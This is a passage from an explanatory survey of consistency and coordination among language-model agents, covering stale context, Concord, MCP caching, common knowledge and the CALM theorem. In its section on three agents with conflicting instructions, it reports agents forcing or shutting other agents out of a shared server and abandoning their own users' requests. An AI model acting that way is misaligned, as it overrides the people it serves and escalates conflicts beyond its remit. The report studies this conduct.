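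Checks at the moment of writing do nothing for an agent that decides not to write, which is a serious gap. At 9:10 the purchasing agent read 40 and placed no order. It saved nothing, so no check ran, and the retailer still has no kettles on the way. One version of Khan's software skips the check for operations that write nothing, and it left stale generation at 3% in a ticket-sorting task. To catch such cases, something has to make the agent reconsider when the facts change.

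### Expiry times and invalidation messages

The simplest way to handle a copy that no agent is about to write is to give it a lifetime. If stock figures expired after 30 minutes, the pricing agent's figure of 40 would expire at 9:30, and the agent would have to read the stock again before the email went out at 10:00. Expiry works without any message from the source, but someone has to guess how long the figure will stay correct. A long lifetime leaves old copies in use, while a short one makes agents fetch the same figure repeatedly. Expiry also doesn't help the purchasing agent unless something runs that agent again after its figure expires.

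Processors use invalidation messages instead. Each core keeps its own copies of the data it is working on. When one core changes an item, the hardware marks the other cores' copies as invalid, and a core that needs the item again fetches the new value. A common version of this scheme is called MESI, after the four states a copy can be in. "Modified" means this core has the only valid copy and main memory is out of date. "Exclusive" means only this core has a copy and it matches main memory. "Shared" means several cores may have valid copies, and "invalid" means the copy must not be used.

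Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, transfers the scheme to agents that share documents. Agents take the place of cores, and a central service keeps track of who holds which version. The aim is mainly to save money. Parakhin compares the scheme with software that sends every document to every agent at every step. With *n* agents and *S* steps, that software sends each document *nS* times. With invalidation, an agent fetches a document once at the start and again only after a change. If agents change a document *W* times, Parakhin's deliberately loose upper limit is *n*(*n* + *W*) fetches, so the share of tokens saved is at least

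1 − (*n* + *W*)/*S*

With 4 agents, 40 steps and 2 changes, that is a saving of 85%. In simulations the saving was 95%, and it was still 84% when half of all actions were changes. These figures are for token use. No language model was used, so they don't show whether agents made better decisions. The comparison also favours the scheme, because the baseline of sending everything to every agent at every step is about the most wasteful method available.

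Parakhin's design is meant to let an agent fall behind by no more than a set number of changes, but the rules printed in the paper do not enforce this limit. The rule for reading does not check it, and with the paper's settings an agent that reads five times in a row would exceed it, although Parakhin reports that an automatic check found no violations. The design also assumes that the central service never crashes or loses contact with the agents, so the CAP theorem's choice between consistency and availability does not arise.

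Slow models cause problems here too. By default, an agent that wants to change a document gets sole control of it for 30 seconds, after which the service takes control back in case the agent has crashed. On slow cloud machines, Parakhin saw the service discard good changes because the model was still writing when its time ran out.

### How Concord repairs an agent's context

Parakhin's scheme controls when an agent fetches a document again, but it does not remove the old text that the model has already read. Liu and colleagues built a system called Concord to do that. They call a context incoherent if it contains at least one stale observation, meaning a result that no longer matches its source. They count an incoherent context as a failure only when the agent treats the stale result as current and produces output that contradicts the source.

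Concord works in three steps:

1. Registration. When a tool returns a result, Concord records where it came from, which version it was, which part of the source it covers and where it sits in the context. The record works in both directions, so Concord can go from a source to every result that depends on it, including results held by other agents.
2. Invalidation. When a source changes, Concord looks up the results that depend on it and works out which ones the change affects. An edit to line 200 of a file does not invalidate a result that covers lines 1 to 50.
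3. Reconciliation. Concord then repairs the affected results. Depending on its settings, it can replace the old text, add a warning, hide the text from the model or force the agent to read the source again.

The version of Concord that Liu and colleagues tested used local files as its sources. It identified each file's version by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. If a file's text had changed only a little, Concord updated it directly in the agent's context. If the new text differed too much from the old, Concord removed the old result and made the agent read the file again.

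The test used 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one document. The researchers put the documents in a folder and altered one or more of the facts needed for each answer, such as a name, a date or a number. As soon as an agent had read an altered sentence, a script restored the original in the folder, but the agent still had the false sentence in its context. An answer counted as right only if it matched the restored documents.

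Liu and colleagues compared Concord with three alternatives. The first left the context unchanged. The second added a one-line alert that a file had changed. The third gave the agent a tool that displayed the old and new text, and it blocked the final answer until the agent had looked at the latest changes.

| Correct answers out of 40 | No help | Alert | Comparison tool | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
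| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |
| Tokens used by all three models | 1.56 million | 1.66 million | 2.65 million | 1.42 million |

All three models also got 40 out of 40 when nobody altered the files, so they were able to answer the questions. Without help, they gave 16 to 25 fewer correct answers under a single kind of interference. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the comparison tool, and 9% fewer than leaving the old text in place.

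A simple alert often did not lead the agents to fetch new information, though they used it well enough once they had it. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 2 of the 8 where it saw the alert and did not reread. In the other 14 cases, the alert appeared only when the agent was already trying to answer, and the agent was right in 4.

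A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the script made every change through the one editing tool that Concord monitors. The test therefore measures how well repair works after detection, which is the easier half of the problem, and not whether Concord can detect changes made in other ways. It also covered only local files and constructed edits, with no agents working at the same time, although Concord's records are designed to cover several agents.

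Concord also doesn't change what the agent has already concluded from the old text. If the pricing agent had written "plenty of stock, send the discount at 10:00" in its plan, Concord could correct the 40 to 0 but would leave the plan unchanged. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, another paper from 2026, is about keeping material derived from the facts, such as plans, up to date along with the facts themselves.

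### What the Model Context Protocol offers

Concord needs a channel that reports changes. For data outside the agent's own computer, the obvious one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its main programming kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when a new version came out on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version provides both expiry times and change notices.

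A program subscribes to notices by opening a connection to the server and listing the changes it should be told about. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) lets the program ask about changes to the lists of available tools, prompts and resources, or about changes to particular resources, such as one file. The server replies with the part of the request it will fulfil, which may not be all of it. In the specification's example, the notice of a changed file contains the file's address but not its new content, so the program has to fetch the file again.

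The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) now requires servers to give resources and the various lists an expiry time, stated as the number of milliseconds a program may treat a result as fresh. It describes this time as a hint, since the data may change sooner. A change notice makes the stored copy stale at once, even if the time has not run out. If a program fails to fetch a new copy, it may keep using the old one, which in CAP theorem terms puts availability ahead of consistency.

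These measures fall far short of keeping every agent current. Servers built with the official Python kit give every result a lifetime of zero unless the programmer sets another, according to the kit's guide to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, and programs are free to ignore the hints. More importantly, neither the expiry times nor the notices cover the results of tool calls. An agent that gets the stock figure by calling a tool that searches the database, rather than by opening a resource with its own address, has nothing to subscribe to. The rules also apply only to the copy stored by the agent's software, so updating the text already in the model's context is left to systems like Concord.

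Agents can also miss notices. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a guide for the Python kit, warns that a server does not queue changes while no program is connected, so a program that loses its connection has to subscribe again and fetch everything it needs. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version also dropped an older feature for resuming a broken stream and receiving lost messages. An agent that has had no notice for an hour can conclude that nothing has changed only if it knows that the connection held.

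In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol roadmap listed as one of its priorities letting servers send messages without a request, so that programs would not have to keep checking for results. This would help the purchasing agent, which needs something to trigger it when the stock changes. The working group responsible also intends to guarantee the order in which messages arrive.

### Sources without versions, and current copies that mislead

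All of these methods except expiry need a version number or a change notice from the source. Expiry needs at least a good guess about how often the source changes. A retailer can arrange all this for its own warehouse database, but most web pages have no reliable version number and don't announce changes. Many don't even have a usable date, as Chen and colleagues found with pages about cars.

For such pages, an agent's software can only fetch the page again and compare it with the earlier copy. Concord's design allows for this, but Liu and colleagues note that checking at intervals can miss rapid changes. Checking also takes time and money for every page in every agent's context, and it doesn't help if the fetching tool returns an old cached copy. The first view is therefore much stronger for a company's own records than for the open web.

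If the source is wrong, as Amazon's old wiki page was, keeping every agent's copy current gives them all the same error. Agents with current copies can also interpret the same text differently, with one reading "40 units" as items and another as cartons.

Agents can also fail to find a fact that is both current and available. Margalit and colleagues measured this in MemClaw, their commercial shared-memory service. In a test of eight facts, the first search after each write found the new fact, with a median time of 0.83 seconds. But when other agents in the same group searched for 40 new facts, 3 of the 120 searches (2.5%) failed to return the right one within 30 seconds. The missed facts were in the store but ranked below similar ones, and the search returned only the top results, so faster updates would not reduce this low failure rate.

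The clearest evidence that matching copies are not enough comes from software whose copies always end up matching. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents write parts of one program at the same time in a shared document. The document used a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure that provides eventual consistency without locks: its copies accept edits independently and merge to the same result whatever order the edits arrive in. Across 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, half of them with agents working in parallel, the copies merged every time without anyone resolving a conflict by hand.

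The programs still contained contradictions, such as two agents declaring the same variable, or one agent's code requiring a number where another's supplied text. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs and put the rate of such conflicts at 5% to 10%. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average 10% or less, so the true rate is unclear. Working in parallel made one task 21% faster and another 39% slower, partly because the parallel agents wrote much more code.

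Timing could also lead agents in Pugachev's system to duplicate work. To claim a piece of work, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds and looked again. If its name was still there, it started. Pugachev gives 50 milliseconds as the median time for an update to reach the other agents, with one in twenty updates taking longer than 200. Two agents could therefore both find their names and start, even though the record would later show only one of them.

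Yu and colleagues expect conflicts over meaning to be common among agents, because agents store evidence, plans and records of past actions, and the links between these are seldom written down. In Pugachev's system, another agent used error reports from the programming language's checker to look for conflicts after the merge. Such a checker can find a variable declared twice but not a discount email that contradicts a closed product page.

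## Second view: agents must also know what the others know

Suppose the retailer has two purchasing agents, and both read at 9:30 that no kettles are left. The figure is current and correct. Each agent orders 50 kettles, so 100 arrive. If each had instead assumed that the other would order them, none would arrive. A better stock figure would not help, because the right order depends on what the other agent is about to do.

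On the second view, this is normal whenever agents' actions have to fit together. What the pricing agent should do depends on what the purchasing agent will do, which in turn depends on what the purchasing agent believes, including about the pricing agent. Synchronising the facts about kettles doesn't tell either agent what the other believes or will do.

Anthropic saw a large-scale version when it had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This was partly competition as well as miscoordination, but the agents would almost certainly have got more done by taking turns.

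### The coordinated attack problem

Sending messages is a limited remedy, as computer scientists illustrate with a story about two generals. Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two divisions of an army wait on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger who may not arrive. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will attack at the same time.

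General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. The message arrives, but A cannot know that, and B would not attack without it, so A needs a reply. B replies but doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A can confirm the reply, but then A has to wait for a confirmation of the confirmation.

A short proof shows that no number of messages is enough. Suppose the generals had a plan that sometimes led to an attack but never to one general attacking alone.

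1. If no message arrives, nobody attacks, because the generals started without a plan.
2. Of all the ways the night could go that end in an attack, pick one in which the fewest messages arrive. By step 1, at least one does.
3. Consider the last message to arrive. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so the sender would have exactly the same information if that message had gone missing. The sender would therefore attack anyway.
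4. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other general must also attack if that message goes missing.
5. The generals would then attack after one message fewer, which contradicts the choice in step 2. No such plan exists.

The proof applies even when every messenger gets through, because each general still has to allow for the possibility that the last messenger did not.

### What simultaneous action requires

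Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained the generals' failure in terms of what they know. In the definition they mostly use, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed. They write *K*ᵢφ for "agent *i* knows φ" and build group knowledge from it:

- *E*φ means that everyone in the group knows φ: *K*₁φ and *K*₂φ and so on.
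- *E*²φ means that everyone knows *E*φ. In general, *E*ᵏ⁺¹φ = *E*(*E*ᵏφ).
- *C*φ means that φ is common knowledge, so every level holds: *E*φ and *E*²φ and *E*³φ, without end.

An extra level of knowledge can matter even when everyone already knows the fact. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But as far as Alice can tell, she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know that either of them was muddy. Alice therefore doesn't know that Bob knows, so *E* holds but *E*² does not.

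Their father now announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately instead, they would have learned nothing.

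No fixed number of levels is enough for the generals, although two muddy children need only *E*². Halpern and Moses proved that under any plan that rules out a lone attack, attacking generals always have common knowledge that both are attacking. When they attack, each general knows that he is attacking and, because the plan rules out a lone attack, that the other is too. Both can work this out from the plan, so each also knows that the other knows it, and the same reasoning applies at every further level.

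Each message that arrives adds at most one level. If any message might be lost, the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have become so if no messages had arrived. For example, two agents with a shared clock need no message to have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Halpern and Moses also proved that the generals' problem remains even if they don't have to attack at the same time, because no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

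Under their definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its observations, however hard it would be to work out. Language models fall well short of this. In *STT-Arena*, for example, agents carried on with plans that new information had made obsolete. The negative results therefore apply in full to language models, but the positive results hold only if real agents draw the necessary conclusions.

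Halpern and Moses also note that all the levels coincide when the agents' knowledge consists of the contents of one shared memory, so that anything one agent knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents that share a database are not in that position, because each acts on its own context and cannot tell what the others have read.

### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

Sensible agents might act on good odds rather than requiring certainty, as the generals do. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which two players fail to act together even though their messages rarely get lost.

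In a version for the kettle retailer, a supplier offers cheap kettles on some mornings. If the purchasing agent then buys a large batch and the pricing agent launches a promotion, each gains 1. An agent that acts alone loses 2, because it has either filled the warehouse with unwanted kettles or advertised kettles the shop doesn't have. Acting on a morning without an offer also loses 2, and doing nothing always gives 0. On a morning with an offer, if an agent believes the other will act with probability *p*, its expected gain from acting is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3.

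Only the pricing agent can see whether there is an offer. If there is, the pricing agent's software sends the purchasing agent a message. The purchasing agent's software automatically confirms it, the pricing agent's software confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance, *e*, of going missing. Before deciding, each agent sees only how many messages its own software has sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives its two situations probabilities of 51% and 49%, which here are the probabilities of no offer and an offer, respectively.

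1. If there is no offer, the pricing agent does nothing.
2. Suppose the purchasing agent has received no message. Either there is no offer (51%), or there is one and the message went missing (49% × 1%, or about 0.5%). The agent is about 99% sure that there is no offer, so it does nothing.
3. Suppose the pricing agent has sent one message and received no reply. Either its message went missing, with probability *e*, or the message arrived and the reply went missing, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that its own message went missing is therefore

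   *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*) = 1/1.99 ≈ 0.5025

In that case the purchasing agent is in the position from step 2 and does nothing. The chance that it acts is at most 0.4975, which is below 2/3, so the pricing agent does nothing either.
4. Suppose the purchasing agent has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, it assigns a probability of 0.5025 to its confirmation being lost. The pricing agent would then be in the position from step 3 and do nothing, so the purchasing agent also does nothing.
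5. The same argument applies after each further message, so both agents choose the safe action however many messages arrive.

On a morning with an offer, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. By then both agents know about the offer, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, yet they still do nothing. A more reliable network would not change this, because as *e* shrinks, 1/(2 − *e*) gets closer to one half but never falls below it. Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

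It does depend on each agent counting only its own losses. Suppose instead that both agents care about the retailer's total result, which is 1 if both act on an offer, −2 if only one acts and 0 if neither does. The pricing agent now also counts the loss of 2 when it holds back and the purchasing agent buys. Holding back therefore gives it −2*p*, and acting still gives *p* − 2(1 − *p*), so acting is better when *p* is above 2/5.

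If 1% of messages are lost, a pricing agent without a reply has a *p* of 0.4975, provided it expects the purchasing agent to act on any message it receives. That is high enough for agents with fully shared goals to escape the trap, unless the loss from acting alone is more than 99 times the gain from acting together. But this works only if each agent expects the other to act after the first message. If each expects the other to hold back, both should still hold back.

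### Enough confidence instead of certainty

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a minimum probability. A fact is common *p*-belief if every agent gives it a probability of at least *p*, every agent gives a probability of at least *p* to the claim that they all do, and so on without end.

They also found a way to check this without going through the endless list. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief if a *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least *p*.

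In the kettle game, the agents can reach the 2/3 they need by sending fewer messages. Suppose the pricing agent's software sends one message and nobody confirms it. Consider the event that there is an offer and the message has arrived. When this happens, the purchasing agent is certain of it because it has the message. The pricing agent is 99% sure, because it expected no reply and learns nothing from silence. The offer is therefore common 0.99-belief, and both agents can act. They succeed together on 99% of mornings with an offer, and the pricing agent acts alone on the other 1%.

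If confirmations can continue without limit, the same event is not even 0.5-evident, because a pricing agent that receives no confirmation assigns a probability of only 0.4975 to its message having arrived.

The confidence an agent needs depends on what is at stake. If joint action gains *g* and acting alone loses *l*, an agent that counts only its own result needs

*p* ≥ *l*/(*g* + *l*)

If acting together gains 1 and acting alone loses 2, the purchasing agent needs to be about 67% sure that the other agent will act too. If the supplier lets it cancel an order for a small fee, so that acting alone loses only 0.25, it needs to be 20% sure. If acting alone loses 20, it needs to be about 95% sure. Making an action easier to undo can therefore help as much as making the network more reliable.

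These examples assume that messages go missing at random and at a known rate. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study a harsher case, in which an opponent chooses which messages to stop. One agent secretly picks a random number between 1 and *R*, the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in its messages. Each agent counts the levels of knowledge about knowledge that the messages have built up, and acts only if its count has reached the secret number.

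The two counts never differ by more than one, so the agents disagree only if the secret number falls in the gap. The opponent cannot see the number, so the chance of disagreement is at most 1/*R*, or 1% after 100 rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better.

### Deadlines and timestamps

Uncertain timing prevents common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose the stock agent sends a message at 9:31 that the kettles are gone. The message does not include the time, but everyone knows that messages take at most a minute. At 9:32 the stock agent knows that the pricing agent has the message. The pricing agent cannot tell when the message was sent, so it has to wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that the stock agent knows it has arrived. Since the message may have arrived as late as 9:32, the stock agent cannot be sure that this wait is over until 9:33.

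Each further level of knowledge, such as the stock agent knowing that the pricing agent knows, takes another minute, so the two never reach common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that this would still be true if messages took at most a nanosecond.

A timestamp solves the problem if both agents use the same clock. If the message includes the words "sent at 9:31", then at 9:32 both agents know that it must have arrived, both know that the other knows this, and so on through every level. Both agents' knowledge now changes at the same moment, even though the message travels no faster.

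Real clocks differ slightly, so Halpern and Moses define timestamped common knowledge, which agents reach when each one's own clock shows an agreed time. If messages take at most 60 seconds and clocks differ by at most 5 seconds, the agreed time for a message sent at 9:31:00 is 9:32:05.

Fagin and colleagues give two reasons why people and computers can coordinate even though perfect common knowledge is out of reach in practice. First, small differences in timing often do not affect the task. The two muddy children can hear their father a few milliseconds apart and still solve the puzzle, as long as neither hears the other's answer before giving their own. Second, most joint work does not need to happen at exactly the same moment.

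| What the agents must do | What they need | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Act at the same instant | Common knowledge | Identical clocks and a time limit on delivery |
| Act when their own clocks show the same time | Timestamped common knowledge | A time limit on delivery and a limit on how far the clocks differ |
| Act within a set time of each other | Common knowledge within a time bound | Messages that reach everyone within that time of each other |
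| All act sooner or later | Eventual common knowledge | Messages that always arrive, however late |
| Probably all act | Common *p*-belief | Messages that usually arrive |

If messages always arrive within an hour, for example, General A can send the order and attack immediately, and General B can attack when it arrives, at most an hour later. Only common *p*-belief allows for messages that never arrive.

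Agents with synchronised clocks and a time limit on message delivery can decide together even if some of them crash. In the FloodSet procedure, every agent repeatedly broadcasts all the proposed values it has heard. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) shows that if at most *t* of *n* agents crash, the rest can all decide in the same round after the smaller of *t* + 1 and *n* − 1 rounds. For example, if at most one of five agents crashes, this takes two rounds.

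### Announcements, acknowledgements and rules for agents

For AI agents, the theory favours public announcements over private messages. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) restates the philosopher David Lewis's conditions for an announcement to be public. A shared event creates common knowledge of a fact if everyone has reason to believe that the event happened, the event indicates the fact to everyone, and it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe the event happened.

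A post in a shared channel can meet these conditions only if the software puts it into every agent's context and every agent knows that the software does this. If agents choose when to open the channel, a post is more like a private message that may not arrive.

Acknowledgements are useful mainly because they let the sender know when to stop resending. If each copy of a message has an independent 1% chance of going missing, the chance that three copies all do is one in a million. (A broken connection would stop all three, so real losses are rarely independent.)

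A single acknowledgement hardly reduces the risk that one agent acts alone, but it can move that risk from one agent to the other. Suppose the purchasing agent buys when the pricing agent's message arrives, and the pricing agent launches its promotion only after receiving a reply. If the reply is lost, the purchasing agent acts alone. This happens on 0.99% of mornings with an offer, whereas without the acknowledgement the pricing agent would act alone on 1% of them. The arrangement is a good one if the retailer can cancel an order, because it cannot recall a promotional email.

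A reply of "message received" is weak evidence that a language model will act on the message, because a fact can be in its context without affecting what it does. A reply that states the resulting action, such as "discount email cancelled", is stronger evidence, and software can check whether the email is still scheduled.

A deadline can determine what happens when an agent doesn't reply. The stock agent could state in its message that the 10:00 email will not go out unless the pricing agent confirms by 9:50 that there are kettles to sell. The stock agent then doesn't need to know whether the pricing agent read the message. But the software that sends the email has to enforce the rule, because otherwise the rule works only if the message arrives.

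Agents also need to know each other's rules to draw conclusions from each other's actions. If the purchasing agent knows that the pricing agent discounts only products with more than 30 units in stock, it can infer from a discount that the pricing agent saw a stock figure above 30. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, analyse such inferences in the cooperative card game Hanabi. In the situation they study, a player can safely make a certain move only if the player knows that a teammate knows the player's strategy and will therefore draw the right conclusion. They also prove that agents need common knowledge of one another's strategies to solve a basic version of the consensus problem.

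The retailer can provide much of this by giving all its agents the same written rules and stating in each agent's instructions that the others have these rules too. This is harder when the agents come from different companies.

These measures assume that agents try to communicate. In the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent never asked the other agents for the missing files, and lead agents submitted their work before replies arrived. Software could have made the lead agents wait for replies or a deadline. An agent that does not realise it has something to ask or tell is harder to fix, and the same problem appears in hidden-profile experiments.

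### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three agents had conflicting orders to rewrite one server's program and did not know what the others had been told. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and each run lasted four hours.

Outcomes differed greatly between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were still unsettled when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. More capable models did not always behave better along the way, and the Mythos models often shut out the other agents before agreeing to a truce.

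Anthropic puts the older models' escalation down partly to their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the runs that ended well, agents recognised that their orders clashed, then apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in. This supports the second view, because understanding why the others acted as they did helped end the fighting. But the agents began every run unaware of each other, so the experiment cannot show how much trouble they would have avoided if they had known about each other from the start.

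This was mainly a conflict of goals, made worse because the agents didn't know each other's instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. The losing agents gave way gracefully, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning what their own users had asked for. Nobody with authority over all three instructions had chosen a language. Better communication between the agents could at most have brought that choice to a human sooner.

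## Third view: leave each decision to a single agent

Suppose the kettle retailer replaces its three agents with one that handles the price, the reorders and the product page. At 9:00 it reads a stock figure of 40 and schedules the discount email. At 9:30 it reads the figure again, gets 0 and closes the page. It still has the scheduled email in its context, so it can cancel the email and order more kettles without a message from anyone.

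On the third view, decisions that have to fit together should usually go to one agent that has all the relevant information. If the job is too big for one agent, the retailer should divide it so that no agent needs to know what the others are doing.

### Decisions that no search could find

The best-known argument for this view is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Context Engineering* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, gives its two principles: agents should share their full histories instead of single messages, and "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

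Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A lead agent assigns the background to one subagent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a job) and the bird to another. The first draws scenery that looks like Super Mario, the second draws a bird from another kind of game, and the lead agent has to combine them. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, explains that sending both subagents the original request is not enough, because in a real job the lead agent has already used tools and made choices that affect how a subagent should interpret the request.

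In the September 2025 interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan went further, arguing that even subagents that start with everything the lead agent has seen can make conflicting choices if they work at the same time. They might pick different styles or write the same code twice. He proposed running them one after another so that each could see what the previous one had done.

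Fresher data would not prevent this kind of divergence. Suppose one agent writes a discount email that limits the offer to one kettle per customer, while another writes a product page that sets no limit. Neither has read anything false. The first agent made up the limit, which was not in any database, and may not have noticed that it was making a choice the other needed to know about. A single agent writing both would have the limit in its context when it wrote the page.

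### What Cognition changed in 2026

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used several agents for some jobs. Yan published a new essay, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", which Cognition's blog summarizes this way: "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In this arrangement, one agent makes the changes and the others advise it.

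ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes how this works. After Devin writes code, a separate agent reviews it. The reviewer starts with only the changes, without the user's instructions or the history of the work. Cognition reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, and that about 58% of them are severe. Cognition argues that models overlook details when their context is long, so a reviewer with a short context notices more. Devin then uses its fuller context to reject suggestions that go against what the user wanted.

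This arrangement abandons the principle that agents should share their full histories, but one agent still decides what goes into the code. The figures come from the company that sells the product, and they don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

For larger jobs, a manager agent splits the work among several copies of Devin. According to Cognition, the copies run in parallel, each with its own tools for running and testing code. Because several agents are writing at once, the single-threaded rule presumably applies within each piece of the job. According to ZenML, Cognition has not solved how a copy should report a discovery that changes what the other copies should do. Cognition still dismisses groups of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction".

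### When several agents are worth their cost

Anthropic also recommends starting with one agent, although it would earn more if its customers ran more of them. According to its guide *Building multi-agent systems*, a group typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Some teams spent months building elaborate groups, then got the same results by improving one agent's instructions. Anthropic recommends several agents when material from one subtask would clutter the context for the next, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when one agent would have too many tools to choose from, often 20 or more.

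It also advises dividing work by the information it requires rather than by type of activity. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the code looks the way it does. One agent can research Asian markets and another European markets. By this rule, the kettle retailer should have given one agent kettles and another toasters, instead of dividing pricing, purchasing and page updates between agents, because for any one product those activities depend on the same facts.

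When a team does need several agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) suggests starting with a lead agent and subagents that have small, well-defined jobs. The lead agent is then a bottleneck. If a security subagent finds a flaw that affects another subagent's design work, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass the information on. After several such handovers, important details often get lost.

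Groups of agents have done best on research tasks. *Context Engineering* cites an internal Anthropic test in which a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though the models used are now old. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reconciles this result with Yan's essay by noting that groups that mainly read are easier to build than those that mainly write. A theorem from distributed computing makes this distinction more precise.

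### The CALM theorem

CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program monotonic if more input never removes anything from its output. If *P*(*S*) is the program's output for a set of facts *S*, then for any larger set *T*

*S* ⊆ *T* ⇒ *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*)

The theorem states that a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistently" means that the order in which messages arrive doesn't change the result. "Coordination" means messages that the machines would have to exchange however the data were divided among them, even if one machine held all the data.

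Suppose the retailer needs a heating element for its own brand of kettle, and three agents each search different trade directories for suppliers. Collecting every supplier that offers the part is monotonic. After an hour, agent A has found two suppliers, agent B has found another and agent C has found none. The combined list has three names, and anything C finds later can only add to it. The agents can report late, twice or in any order without changing the final list, and none of them needs the others' results.

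Concluding that no supplier offers the part is not monotonic, because more input can remove something from the output. Let *N*(*S*) contain the statement "no supplier" if the pages in *S* list none, and otherwise be empty. *N* contains the statement before anyone has read a page, and becomes empty once an agent reads a page that lists a supplier. If A and B have found nothing, they cannot yet tell the retailer to redesign the kettle, because C may still find a supplier. They need to know that C has finished, and they cannot infer that from C's silence. Even an agent that had every page would have to check with the others that there were no more.

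The same distinction applies to claims about prices. One offer at £3 shows that the retailer can get the part for £3 or less, and no later offer can change that. But an agent needs all the reports to say that £3 is the lowest price.

The test is better than the distinction between reading and writing. Establishing that no supplier exists takes only reading, but splitting that task among agents without coordination is unsafe. Agents can safely split the work of adding names to a shared list, even though it involves writing.

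Sometimes a change of design makes more of the work safe. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an Amazon shopping cart stored on several servers that may receive a customer's requests in different orders. The servers can keep added items in one growing set and removed items in another, so they all end up with the same cart. Checkout is still a problem because a server may not yet have received the last change. The customer's browser can send a list of all earlier changes with the checkout request, and each server waits until it has them. Similarly, a lead agent could write down at the start which 12 directories the others will search, and conclude that there is no supplier only after it has all 12 reports.

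The original proof covered only programs in one database language, running on a simplified model of a network. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) extends the result to a much wider class of tasks, including those with several acceptable outcomes, and works out what coordination the other tasks require. His example is an election with three voters. After two votes for the same candidate, officials can announce the winner without waiting for the third. After one vote for each candidate, they can announce "no majority" as a provisional result, because a later winner would add to that statement without contradicting it. To announce it as final, they have to close the polls, which rules out results that were still possible.

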